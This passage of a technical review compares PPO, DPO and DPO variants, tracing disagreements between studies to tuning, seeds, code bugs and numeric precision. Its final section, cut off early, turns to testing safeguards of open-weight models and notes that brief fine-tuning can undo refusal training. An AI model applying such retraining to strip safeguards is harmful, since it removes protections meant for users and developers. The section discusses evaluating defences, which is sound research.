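PPO leaves far more choices to the programmer than DPO does. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists five settings for DPO, 14 for PPO and four more for PPO's reward model. PPO implementations also differ in their code. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five open implementations on eight coding choices, including how to rescale rewards and where the value network gets its starting weights. No two implementations matched on all eight, and all five shared only one choice, rescaling the advantages.

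### PPO with and without three additions

ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO, but DPO often scored highest on academic benchmarks. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) set out to explain this discrepancy in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* argues that DPO's loss permits bad solutions that PPO's objective rules out. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The data contain one pair, in which people prefer the first answer to the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, even if the model gives the unseen third answer 90% of the time. PPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model would be infinite in that case. The example is extreme, since real language models give almost any answer some probability and the penalty is therefore finite.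 In a small simulation, though, DPO raised the probability of an answer that was missing from the data, from 0.11 to 0.23.

Xu and colleagues then added three techniques to a basic PPO program, one at a time. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a common average and spread. A larger batch uses more answers for each round of updates. An averaged reference model slowly follows the model in training, so the drift penalty restrains the trained model less. The table shows a reward score for dialogue and the share of programming problems solved within five attempts, at three levels of difficulty. In iterative DPO, the model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs.

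| Method | Dialogue | Code, introductory | Code, interview | Code, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + averaged reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 0.611 | – | – | – |
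| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

On code, basic PPO did worse than iterative DPO at every level, but adding advantage normalisation alone was enough to put PPO ahead at all of them. On dialogue, basic PPO was already ahead, and the three additions together gained only 0.012. Missing additions could therefore explain poor PPO results on code, but not on this dialogue task.

Xu and colleagues say the larger batch helped most, but in their table, advantage normalisation adds more at all three levels of the code test (20.1, 9.0 and 3.5 points, compared with 4.2, 3.2 and 2.9 for the larger batch). The gain measured for each technique could also have been different if they had added the techniques in another order.

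They tuned the two methods unevenly. For DPO, they tried several batch sizes but only one learning rate, and trained for two epochs on dialogue and one on code. They trained PPO for five epochs on dialogue and 16 on code, and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. In a separate test, changing $\beta$, which sets the strength of the drift penalty, hardly affected DPO's dialogue score (0.597 to 0.611). A different penalty would therefore probably not have closed the gap, though a different learning rate might have.

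The safety results depend even more on how the researchers set up DPO. On a dataset that labels answers as safe or unsafe, PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%, starting from the same model. DPO rose to 71.8% when the starting model had first learned from safe answers, and to 95.8% when Xu and colleagues also removed pairs whose two answers had the same safety label. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%. Researchers could therefore report a 44-point safety advantage for PPO or none, depending on which version of DPO they used. PPO still scored much higher on helpfulness, at 1.69 compared with −2.96 for iterative DPO.

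### Separating data, algorithm and reward model

Ivison and colleagues varied one part of the process at a time, starting from a 13-billion-parameter model called Tülu 2. They averaged scores over six categories, from factual knowledge to safety, and the starting model scored 56.8.

| Change | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Best instead of worst of 14 preference datasets, using DPO | +9.5 |
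| PPO instead of DPO, average over five datasets | +0.7 |
| Reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion | +0.2 to +0.6 |
| Reward model trained on a mixture of datasets instead of the best one | −0.6 to −1.0 |
| More mathematics and coding prompts during PPO | −0.3 to −0.7 |

The choice of data mattered about 14 times as much as the choice of algorithm. Comparing DPO trained on the best dataset in one paper with PPO trained on an average dataset in another would make DPO appear much better.

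PPO led on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. A paired t-test across the datasets gives a $t$ of 3.0, just above the significance threshold of 2.8. But the lead is close to the size of ordinary variation between runs. Ivison and colleagues report two scores for the same PPO set-up on the best dataset, 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in a test of batch sizes. DPO scored 61.0 on that dataset, so PPO's lead is 1.2 or 0.7 points, depending on which score is used.

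PPO's average advantage of 2.3 points on safety depends on one dataset, Chatbot Arena, which consists of conversations rated by volunteers. PPO scored 79.4 on safety with that dataset and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points worse on average. Across all five, it was 2.5 points worse on truthfulness and 2.9 points better on coding.

Ivison and colleagues took DPO's settings from earlier work after pilot experiments, but tried several values of PPO's drift penalty, which they found important. The true gap is less than a point, so a little extra tuning of PPO could account for much of it. PPO also took about three days to train, plus ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

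Ivison and colleagues' results on batch size seem to contradict those of Xu and colleagues. Raising the batch from 64 prompts to 512 cut PPO's training time from 60 hours to 12 but lowered its score from 61.7 to 61.1. However, the same batch size can describe quite different training procedures. Ivison and colleagues kept each update at 64 answers, so by the later updates the answers came from an outdated version of the model, while Xu and colleagues split their batch of 512 into four larger updates.

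### Four seeds and one learning rate

Huang and colleagues reproduced a 2020 OpenAI project that used PPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and documented 25 details of the process. Six concern the data, ten the reward model, six PPO itself, and three the general set-up and initial training. The study did not try to rank PPO and DPO.

Some of these details are easy to miss but have large effects. Many programs use the same token to mark the end of an answer and to fill the unused space after it. Training then ignores the end marker along with the filler, so the model may never learn to stop. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, must be off for PPO; otherwise the same answer gets different probabilities on each pass, and PPO's probability ratios no longer start at 1.

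OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate at each stage. Huang and colleagues used one rate throughout and trained models of three sizes with four seeds each. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred summaries from the best of the largest models to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. At the smallest size, one billion parameters, two runs scored higher than the others on the objective PPO maximises, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Those summaries included long strings of words without spaces.

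If half the runs fail this way, a researcher who uses one seed has an even chance of concluding that PPO doesn't work. Choosing the run with the highest reward would be worse, because here it would select a failed run. A weak reward model is one likely cause. The smallest reward model matched GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger ones.

Summary length was another confound. Rescaling the rewards in each batch lowered PPO's win rate, but it also made the summaries shorter. Among summaries of similar length, PPO did about equally well with and without rescaling.

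Huang and colleagues also tested DPO as a reward model, using $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its score for an answer. At all three model sizes, it picked the human-preferred summary less often than an ordinary reward model did. They used the reward model's learning rate for DPO without tuning it separately, so the result may not hold for well-tuned DPO.

### A larger comparison favours DPO

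In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in over 3,500 training runs. They gave each algorithm the same computing budget and tried three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their list of top performers includes DPO but not PPO.

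The table shows how often a grader preferred each trained model's answers to the starting model's. GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline are related to PPO but simpler. GRPO needs no value network because it compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE has no clipping rule.

| Algorithm | Summaries, small grader | Summaries, large grader | Helpfulness, small grader | Helpfulness, large grader |
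|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54% | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| DPO | 62% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 69% | 64% | 69% |
| GRPO | 65% | 75% | 63% | 68% |

DPO leads PPO by 8 to 11 points. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so the gap between two algorithms has a standard deviation of about five points from the choice of prompts alone. This makes the lead suggestive but not overwhelming, even before accounting for differences between training seeds. The larger grader was also right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, no win rate could exceed 70%, but GRPO's was 75%, so the errors may favour some algorithms over others.

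### Why the studies disagree

The studies used the names "PPO" and "DPO" for rather different procedures. The learning rates below are in ten-millionths.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | DPO's training pairs | DPO learning rate | PPO learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 7–34 billion | Fixed, or new each round | 10 | 100 | PPO ahead |
| Ivison and colleagues | 13 billion | Fixed | 5 | 10 | PPO ahead by 0.7 |
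| Huang and colleagues | 1–6.9 billion | Fixed | 30 | 30 | No ranking |
| Spangher and colleagues | 2 billion | New during training | 1 | 1 or 10 | DPO ahead |

Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences as the model changed. This removes one of PPO's main advantages, learning from the model's current answers. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, a similar switch from fixed preference pairs to iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap with PPO.

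PPO and DPO got the same number of tuning tries, but PPO has more settings that can go wrong. The third PPO setting that Spangher and colleagues varied was the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They tried 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, while the other three studies used 0.7 or 1.0. The sweep didn't cover any of Xu and colleagues' three additions. On every task, the best learning rate for DPO was the lowest one tried, so a wider search might have improved DPO too.

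Model size may also matter. Li points out that a study that uses only one model size can't show whether the rankings change with size, and Huang and colleagues' failed runs suggest that PPO is fragile when the models are small. Spangher and colleagues likewise found it harder to train against a reward model when both models were small.

But small models can't fully explain PPO's weaker results, because GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline used the same models and rewards and did about as well as DPO. The cause is more likely specific to PPO, such as its value network, its clipping or the settings for either. Ivison and colleagues saw PPO become severely unstable when its value network learned too slowly to give reliable advantage estimates.

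The conflicting helpfulness results remain unexplained. Xu and colleagues used the same Anthropic data, and even their PPO without any of the three additions beat iterative DPO, 0.706 to 0.678. Spangher and colleagues found DPO ahead by ten points. Neither group ran the other's PPO code, so the difference could come from the model, the reward, the code or the settings.

### Averaging errors in training software

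Two programs with identical settings can train differently if they average the loss differently. When a batch is too large for memory, a program can split it into pieces and add up their gradients, which is called gradient accumulation. Suppose one piece has 900 tokens (words or parts of words) with an average loss of 1, and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 3. The correct average over all the tokens is 1.2. Averaging the two pieces' averages gives 2.0, because each token in the short piece then counts nine times as much as one in the long piece. Hugging Face corrected this error in its widely used Transformers library in 2024.

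The fault distorts any loss that averages over tokens, including the usual loss for learning from example answers. Standard DPO calculates one loss per pair, so it still gives the right result as long as each piece contains the same number of pairs.

Length normalisation has a similar effect when it's part of the algorithm. The original GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length. If two equally bad answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, each token in the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, used a version of GRPO without this division and had to fix a bug in one library's implementation of it.

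### When the sampling and training programs disagree

Reinforcement learning for language models usually involves two programs, a fast one that generates the answers and another that calculates the updates. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The answers used for training therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different parts.

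Qi and colleagues traced most of this mismatch to the number format. The next number after 1 that can be represented is about 1.008 in BF16, the usual format, and about 1.001 in FP16, which uses the same amount of memory. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

They then trained a model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve 20–80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100%. They ran each algorithm in two libraries, VeRL and Oat. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in VeRL and 84% in Oat before collapsing. A version with a correction for the mismatch peaked at 82% in VeRL and 88% in Oat. Comparing the corrected version in VeRL (82%) with plain GRPO in Oat (84%) would have wrongly suggested that the correction hurt performance. With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared, because much of the gap had come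 from how well each algorithm handled rounding errors.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect by building a sampling program whose probabilities exactly match the training program's. On a 30-billion-parameter model, reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with the standard sampler, but reached 0.753 with the matching one. In a separate test on a smaller model, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the wrong direction during the first ten updates with the standard sampler, and none did with the matching one. The measured distance between successive policies, a common warning sign, stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps of one failing run.

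Researchers disagree about what causes the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that it grows out of unstable training rather than being a fixed rounding error, and reports that lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer suppresses it. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the rounding part stays roughly constant during training, while another part comes from sampling with outdated weights and changes with each update. Both remedies could still work, since small errors may do lasting damage only when the updates are large.

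DPO on fixed pairs avoids this mismatch during training because it doesn't sample. A comparison in BF16 can therefore put PPO at a disadvantage unrelated to its update rule. It is uncertain how much this affected the earlier PPO–DPO studies. The mismatch grows with answer length, and Qi and colleagues allowed up to 8,000 tokens, compared with 53 for Huang and colleagues' summaries and 256 for Xu and colleagues' dialogue task.

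## Whether variants of DPO improve on the original under equal conditions

Researchers have published dozens of alternatives to DPO's loss since 2023, usually reporting that the new loss beats DPO's. Two variants can share data, a starting model and nearly all their code, so comparing them fairly should be easier than comparing PPO with DPO. Controlled studies still disagree about which variants are better, partly because a hyperparameter value that suits one loss can be far too high or low for another.

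### Three changes to the loss

For an answer $y$, let $r(y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which measures how much training has raised the answer's probability. DPO's loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta[r(y_w) - r(y_l)])$. The loss keeps falling as the gap $r(y_w) - r(y_l)$ grows, however large the gap already is.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target for the gap instead:

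$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, and the loss penalises a gap of 7 as much as a gap of 3.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, $\bar{\ell}(y)$, and asks the preferred answer to win by a margin $\gamma$:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar{\ell}(y_w) - \bar{\ell}(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

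Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argued that an answer's average log-probability per token is closer to what a model uses when it generates text than the score used in DPO. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average in only about half of their training pairs. Dividing by length matters because long answers have low total probabilities, and a loss based on totals pushes the model towards long, poor answers.

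Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also has no reference model. With $p(y) = e^{\bar{\ell}(y)}$, its loss is:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

The first term of ORPO's loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. ORPO therefore combines SFT and preference training in one stage, while DPO does them in separate stages.

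Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2. In this test, a language model compares answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is corrected for answer length. The largest gap was on a 7B Mistral model, where SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons, DPO 15.1%, ORPO 14.7% and IPO 11.8%.

### Twenty losses in one codebase

Li tested 20 losses, including the original DPO, in a framework called OXRL, where two runs differ only in the loss. Li used each loss to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with five seeds, on pairs of the model's own solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The score is the share of 1,319 test problems the trained model answered correctly. Eleven variants averaged above DPO and eight below it.

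| Loss | Average score | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026. No variant beat DPO at that level. ORPO had the highest average, but its difference from DPO was not significant. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it did worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use the original DPO.

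The design could certify only a very large improvement. If a variant's scores vary as much as DPO's, with a standard deviation of 2.27, Welch's test at the corrected threshold needs a $t$ of about 4.30. The smallest measured gap that would pass is therefore:

$$4.30 \times 2.27 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \approx 6.2 \text{ points}$$

A variant would have to be truly better than DPO by almost eight points to have an 80% chance of passing the significance test. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect effects of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations, which is far too optimistic. A test with five seeds would detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations only about 20% of the time, even at the ordinary 5% level. One point is also less than half of DPO's standard deviation.

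The non-significant result leaves open whether ORPO performs better than DPO. At the corrected level, the confidence interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about two points worse than DPO to ten points better. Showing that two losses are practically equal would require an interval within a small range around zero, such as one point either way. About 12 seeds per loss would have been enough to detect a true gap of four points most of the time.

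Even if ORPO's advantage over DPO is real, it might come mostly from the SFT term in ORPO's loss, which DPO's loss lacks, and not from how ORPO handles preferences. Plain SFT scored 54.4% at this size, slightly more than ORPO.

### Runs that ignored the seed

OXRL's data sampler, which sets the order of the training examples, didn't use the run's random seed. OXRL uses PyTorch's sampler for training on several processors. That sampler has its own seed, which defaults to zero, and OXRL didn't pass it the run's seed. Nothing else was random in methods that train on fixed data, because the starting weights came from an existing model. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with each of the seeds 42, 123 and 456.

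Li found the fault after the experiments, corrected it, and retrained five methods at that size with three seeds each. One of them, KTO, learns from single answers marked good or bad.

| Method | Score before the fix | Average after the fix | Range after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7% | 54.4% | 53.9–55.2% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.2% | 52.0–52.5% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.2% | 48.9–53.2% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.1% | 48.2–49.6% |
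| SimPO | 43.4% | 38.7% | 36.9–41.1% |

The ranking stayed the same, but the fixed data order had inflated the scores of both DPO and SimPO, whose new runs all scored below their old ones. IPO's lead over DPO grew from 1.2 points to 3.2. Welch's test on the six new IPO and DPO scores gives a p-value of about 0.011, which would miss the threshold for 19 variants but pass the 0.017 threshold for the three variants in the rerun. The rerun also casts doubt on DPO's standard deviation of 2.27, which enters all 19 comparisons. If DPO varies as little as its three new scores suggest, ORPO's four-point lead would have passed easily.

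Li reran DPO twice at three billion parameters, with scores of 16.5% and 12.4%, and reran three other methods once each. The paper lists no reruns for the smallest models, the 7B models or the 100 runs behind the 20-loss table.

That table has an unresolved problem. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with identical loss values on all five seeds, a sign of the same fault. Yet the table lists a spread for every loss, from 0.6 to 5.1 points. The test always picked the model's most likely next token, so identical models should have scored identically. If each of those 12 losses produced the same model on all five seeds, their spreads come from testing rather than training, and their p-values don't measure what they appear to.

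### One setting for two different scales

Li used a learning rate of 0.000001 for every method and lists $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO, with a SimPO margin of 0.5. Li also reports using the published defaults for each of the 20 losses, but Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. SimPO's scores in the 20-loss table and in the rerun are within half a point of each other, so Li probably used $\beta = 0.1$ for SimPO in both.

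A $\beta$ of 0.1 has quite different effects in DPO and SimPO. DPO multiplies it by a difference summed over the whole answer, which can run to hundreds of tokens, while SimPO multiplies it by a difference per token. To reach a margin of 0.5 with $\beta = 0.1$, SimPO needs a per-token gap of 5 in log-probability, so tokens in the preferred answer must be, on average, about 150 times as likely as those in the rejected one. With $\beta = 2.5$ and a margin of 1.25, both within the recommended ranges, a factor of 1.6 is enough.

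The setting also changes which pairs the model learns from. SimPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the current per-token gap:

| Per-token gap $d$ | Weight with $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Weight with $\beta = 2.5$, $\gamma = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

With the settings that SimPO's inventors recommend, training gives almost no weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. With Li's settings, it gives them almost as much weight as the rest, and SimPO has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses the same weighting and concludes that it makes SimPO highly sensitive to $\beta$ and hard to tune. The 11.5-point deficit is therefore good evidence about SimPO with Li's settings but weak evidence about SimPO with the recommended ones.

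The deficit also disappeared on other tests. On MATH, a set of harder problems, SimPO scored 26.7% and DPO 26.5%. The five methods Li tested on MATH scored within 0.54 points of each other. None of these tests measures harmlessness, so the study can't show which loss makes a model safer.

### SimPO's first place at seven billion parameters

On the 7B model, the order of the methods reversed, with SimPO first and SFT last. Li attributes the change to model size, but the ranking depends on how the scoring program extracts answers. Strict matching accepts a number only in the expected format, while flexible extraction also accepts other formats.

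| 7B model | Strict matching | Flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

Under flexible extraction DPO is first and SimPO fourth. Li reports both sets of scores and explains that SimPO's advantage lies in well-formatted answers.

The two-point lead over DPO under strict matching could in any case be due to chance. These scores predate the seed fix, so even when Li ran a method twice, both runs produced the same model. With 1,319 test problems, the choice of problems alone gives the gap between two such scores a standard deviation of up to about 1.4 points, and differences between training runs add to that.

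Format also distorts the comparison across model sizes. The untrained three-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict matching and 62.9% under flexible extraction. SFT and DPO raised the strict score to 18.0% and 16.5%, respectively, but lowered the flexible score to 44.3% and 42.9%. Training therefore appears to help under strict matching and to do serious damage under flexible extraction. DPO's gain between the two larger sizes is 68 points under strict matching but 42 points under flexible extraction.

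Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but trained the 7B model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The two techniques gave similar results at 3B. That doesn't completely rule out LoRA as a cause of the reversal, because nobody trained the 7B model in full.

### A separate search for each loss

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave each method its own settings but the same structure. Each model first went through SFT and then trained on preferences alone. They also added a $\beta$ to ORPO and a related method, ASFT, which both lacked one.

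Separating ORPO's SFT and preference stages was enough to reverse its ranking against DPO. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one-stage ORPO scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 23.4%, but ORPO's preference term alone, applied after a separate SFT stage, scored 24.1%. The one-stage version scored lower even though it was tuned over 24 combinations of settings, compared with three learning rates for the two-stage version. Adding the SFT stage while keeping ORPO's full loss didn't help (13.4%), so the gain came from moving the SFT term out of the preference stage. An advocate of ORPO could object that combining the stages is the whole point of the method. The 24.1% shows that ORPO's way of comparing answers is as good as DPO's, but 14.8% is still the relevant score for someone who wants a single stage.

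In their main experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight methods on the same model. Four use a pairwise loss, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four use a pointwise loss, which raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score separately.

| Method | Type | Best setting | Average of best three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
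| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3% | 25.7% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 27.0% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 20.3% |

The four pairwise methods score within 1.5 points of each other, and the test's standard error is about 0.8 points for each. ORPO has the highest score in any single setting but the lowest average of the four over three settings, so its first place may be luck. The paper concludes that after tuning, every method is similar to DPO or worse, which fits these numbers if "similar" includes a lead of about a point.

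The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is more convincing. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, and the result held on a 7B Mistral model. The number of combinations tried ranged from seven for SimPO to 36 for NCA, and the pointwise methods generally had more, so unequal tuning would have favoured them. The differences nearly vanished on a smaller Llama model and on an easy summarising task where almost every method won over 90% of comparisons.

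Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest a cause. Adding the same amount to both answers' scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one, so pointwise methods may use some of the model's capacity to adjust the general level of the scores for each prompt. In a toy experiment with 1,000 seeds, tiny networks learned equally well from both types of loss when the general score level in the data was the same for every prompt. When that level varied, medium-sized networks learned better from pairwise losses.

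Their mathematics results also test Li's findings. After a separate hyperparameter search for each method on a 7B Qwen 2.5 model, DPO scored 83.0% on GSM8K, ORPO 83.0%, IPO 82.4% and SimPO 78.9%. DPO's best $\beta$ was 0.1, the value Li used for both DPO and SimPO, while SimPO's best was 20, which is 200 times higher. SimPO scored lowest although its search was far larger than DPO's, covering 11 values of $\beta$ and six margin ratios. However, 20 was the highest $\beta$ they tried, so SimPO might have improved with a higher one.

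Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) also tuned DPO and SimPO separately in *Pre-DPO* and found that the winner depended on the starting model and data. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO led by 34.7% to 24.8% when training started from the Qwen 2.5 7B base model after SFT. When it started from the official instruction-tuned version, DPO led by 52.2% to 51.7%. The preferred and rejected answers differed more in length in the data used with the base model, which may favor SimPO's length correction. DPO's best $\beta$ with the base model was 0.005, the lowest value they tried, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found a best value of 0.003 for DPO on their larger Llama model. A wider search might therefore have narrowed the ten-point gap.

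### Typical settings on safety data

Few people can run searches of this size, and the result from the best of many settings doesn't show what a user with a small budget should expect. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, criticise papers that compare the best version of a new method with a baseline on default settings. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that adds SimPO's division by length. The training pairs came from a safety dataset, and the test prompts, which covered helpfulness and safety, came from a different source.

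At their best settings, the three methods had nearly equal average scores from a reward model, and DPO's answers beat SimPO's 47.5% of the time. When each method used a setting at the 75th percentile of its own results, DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3%, and many DPO runs barely improved on the starting model. Someone who could try only a few settings would therefore have done better with either length-corrected method.

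This robustness depends partly on which settings were searched. The search covered $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO, a fifty-fold range, and from 1.0 to 2.5 for SimPO, a range that earlier work had already found to be good. A wider range will usually include more bad settings. If the SimPO search had extended down to 0.1, SimPO might have looked much less robust. The reward model gave a single score for answer quality, so the results don't show how often each model gave a harmful answer.

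### DPO's best settings move

The best settings can change even when the loss function stays the same. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with a grid of learning rates and values of $\beta$. At four billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best version would beat the worst about 84% of the time. DPO's whole improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model.

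The best learning rate for chat rose from the smallest model to the next, then fell as the models grew. Nine combinations of settings were common to all sizes. Their rankings agreed fairly well between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but every correlation between a model in one group and a model in the other was negative. On an average of all 11 benchmarks, the best combination at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at four billion. Changing the preference data had a similar effect on the two largest models, where the best combination from one dataset was the worst of the nine on another.

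This matters for any study that fixes one learning rate and compares methods across model sizes, as Li's did. If one loss needs a lower rate in a larger model and another doesn't, their ranking can change with size even though neither method has become better. Mahadik and colleagues tested only DPO, so they can't show that this happened in Li's experiment.

The way to choose settings that needs the least compute is to take those with the lowest validation loss, which is the DPO loss on pairs kept out of training. Mahadik and colleagues found that this works badly. On a scale where 0 is the best combination of settings and 1 the worst, the combinations chosen this way averaged 0.53 across all benchmarks and 0.62 on chat. One cause is that $\beta$ is part of the loss. If $r(y_w) - r(y_l)$ is 10, the loss is 0.64 with $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.51 with $\beta = 0.04$, although the model is equally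 good at telling the two answers apart. But comparing only runs with the same $\beta$ didn't solve the problem, since the correlation between low loss and good results still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67.

Short trial runs were more useful, because the ranking of settings across all benchmarks after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed, so some differences between individual settings, and some reversals between model sizes, may be due to chance.

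### Same settings or separate searches

The studies ask different questions. Using the same settings for every loss shows what happens when someone with a working DPO recipe changes only the loss. A separate search shows how well each loss can do, at least within the range and budget of the search. SimPO's results against DPO vary widely under both designs:

| Study | Model and test | Settings | SimPO minus DPO |
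|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Same | −11.5 |
| Li | Qwen 7B, GSM8K, strict | Same | +2.0 |
| Li | Qwen 7B, GSM8K, flexible | Same | −4.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen 7B, GSM8K | Separate | −4.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Separate | +0.8 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen 7B base, AlpacaEval 2 | Separate | +9.9 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen 7B instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Separate | −0.5 |

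Searching hyperparameters separately for each method removed the most extreme result against SimPO, but no method was consistently best. The remaining differences could come from the data, the starting model or the breadth of each search.

Searching hyperparameters separately for each loss is the fairer way to test whether one loss is better than another, because no single value of $\beta$ is neutral between losses that use it on different scales. Spangher and colleagues did this in their comparison of 17 algorithms, but the best result of a search is partly luck. Gorbatovski and colleagues used four seeds in their mathematics tests, but the seeds apparently varied only the testing, since the untrained model's scores also vary across them. Li repeated the training but not the search.

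A study of small models could both tune each loss and repeat its best setting with several seeds. Li's 100 runs took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, or 0.3 hours each. At that rate, trying 18 settings for each of the 20 losses would take 108 hours, and repeating the best setting of each with five new seeds would take another 30. The total of 138 hours is well below the 235 that Li's whole project used.

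## When the test's own code decides whether a safeguard holds

Developers claim that some safety methods keep a language model safe even if someone else retrains it. To test this claim, researchers have to retrain the model themselves, which means choosing the code, the settings and the seed. Those choices can bring all the confounds of training into the test. If the retraining attack is badly tuned, the safeguard looks stronger than it is, just as a new method looks better than it is when compared with a badly tuned baseline.

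### Safeguards for models that anyone can retrain

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and train it further. A few steps of such training can undo ordinary refusal training, and the developer can't monitor the copies. A durable safeguard would survive changes to the weights, or at least be much harder to remove.

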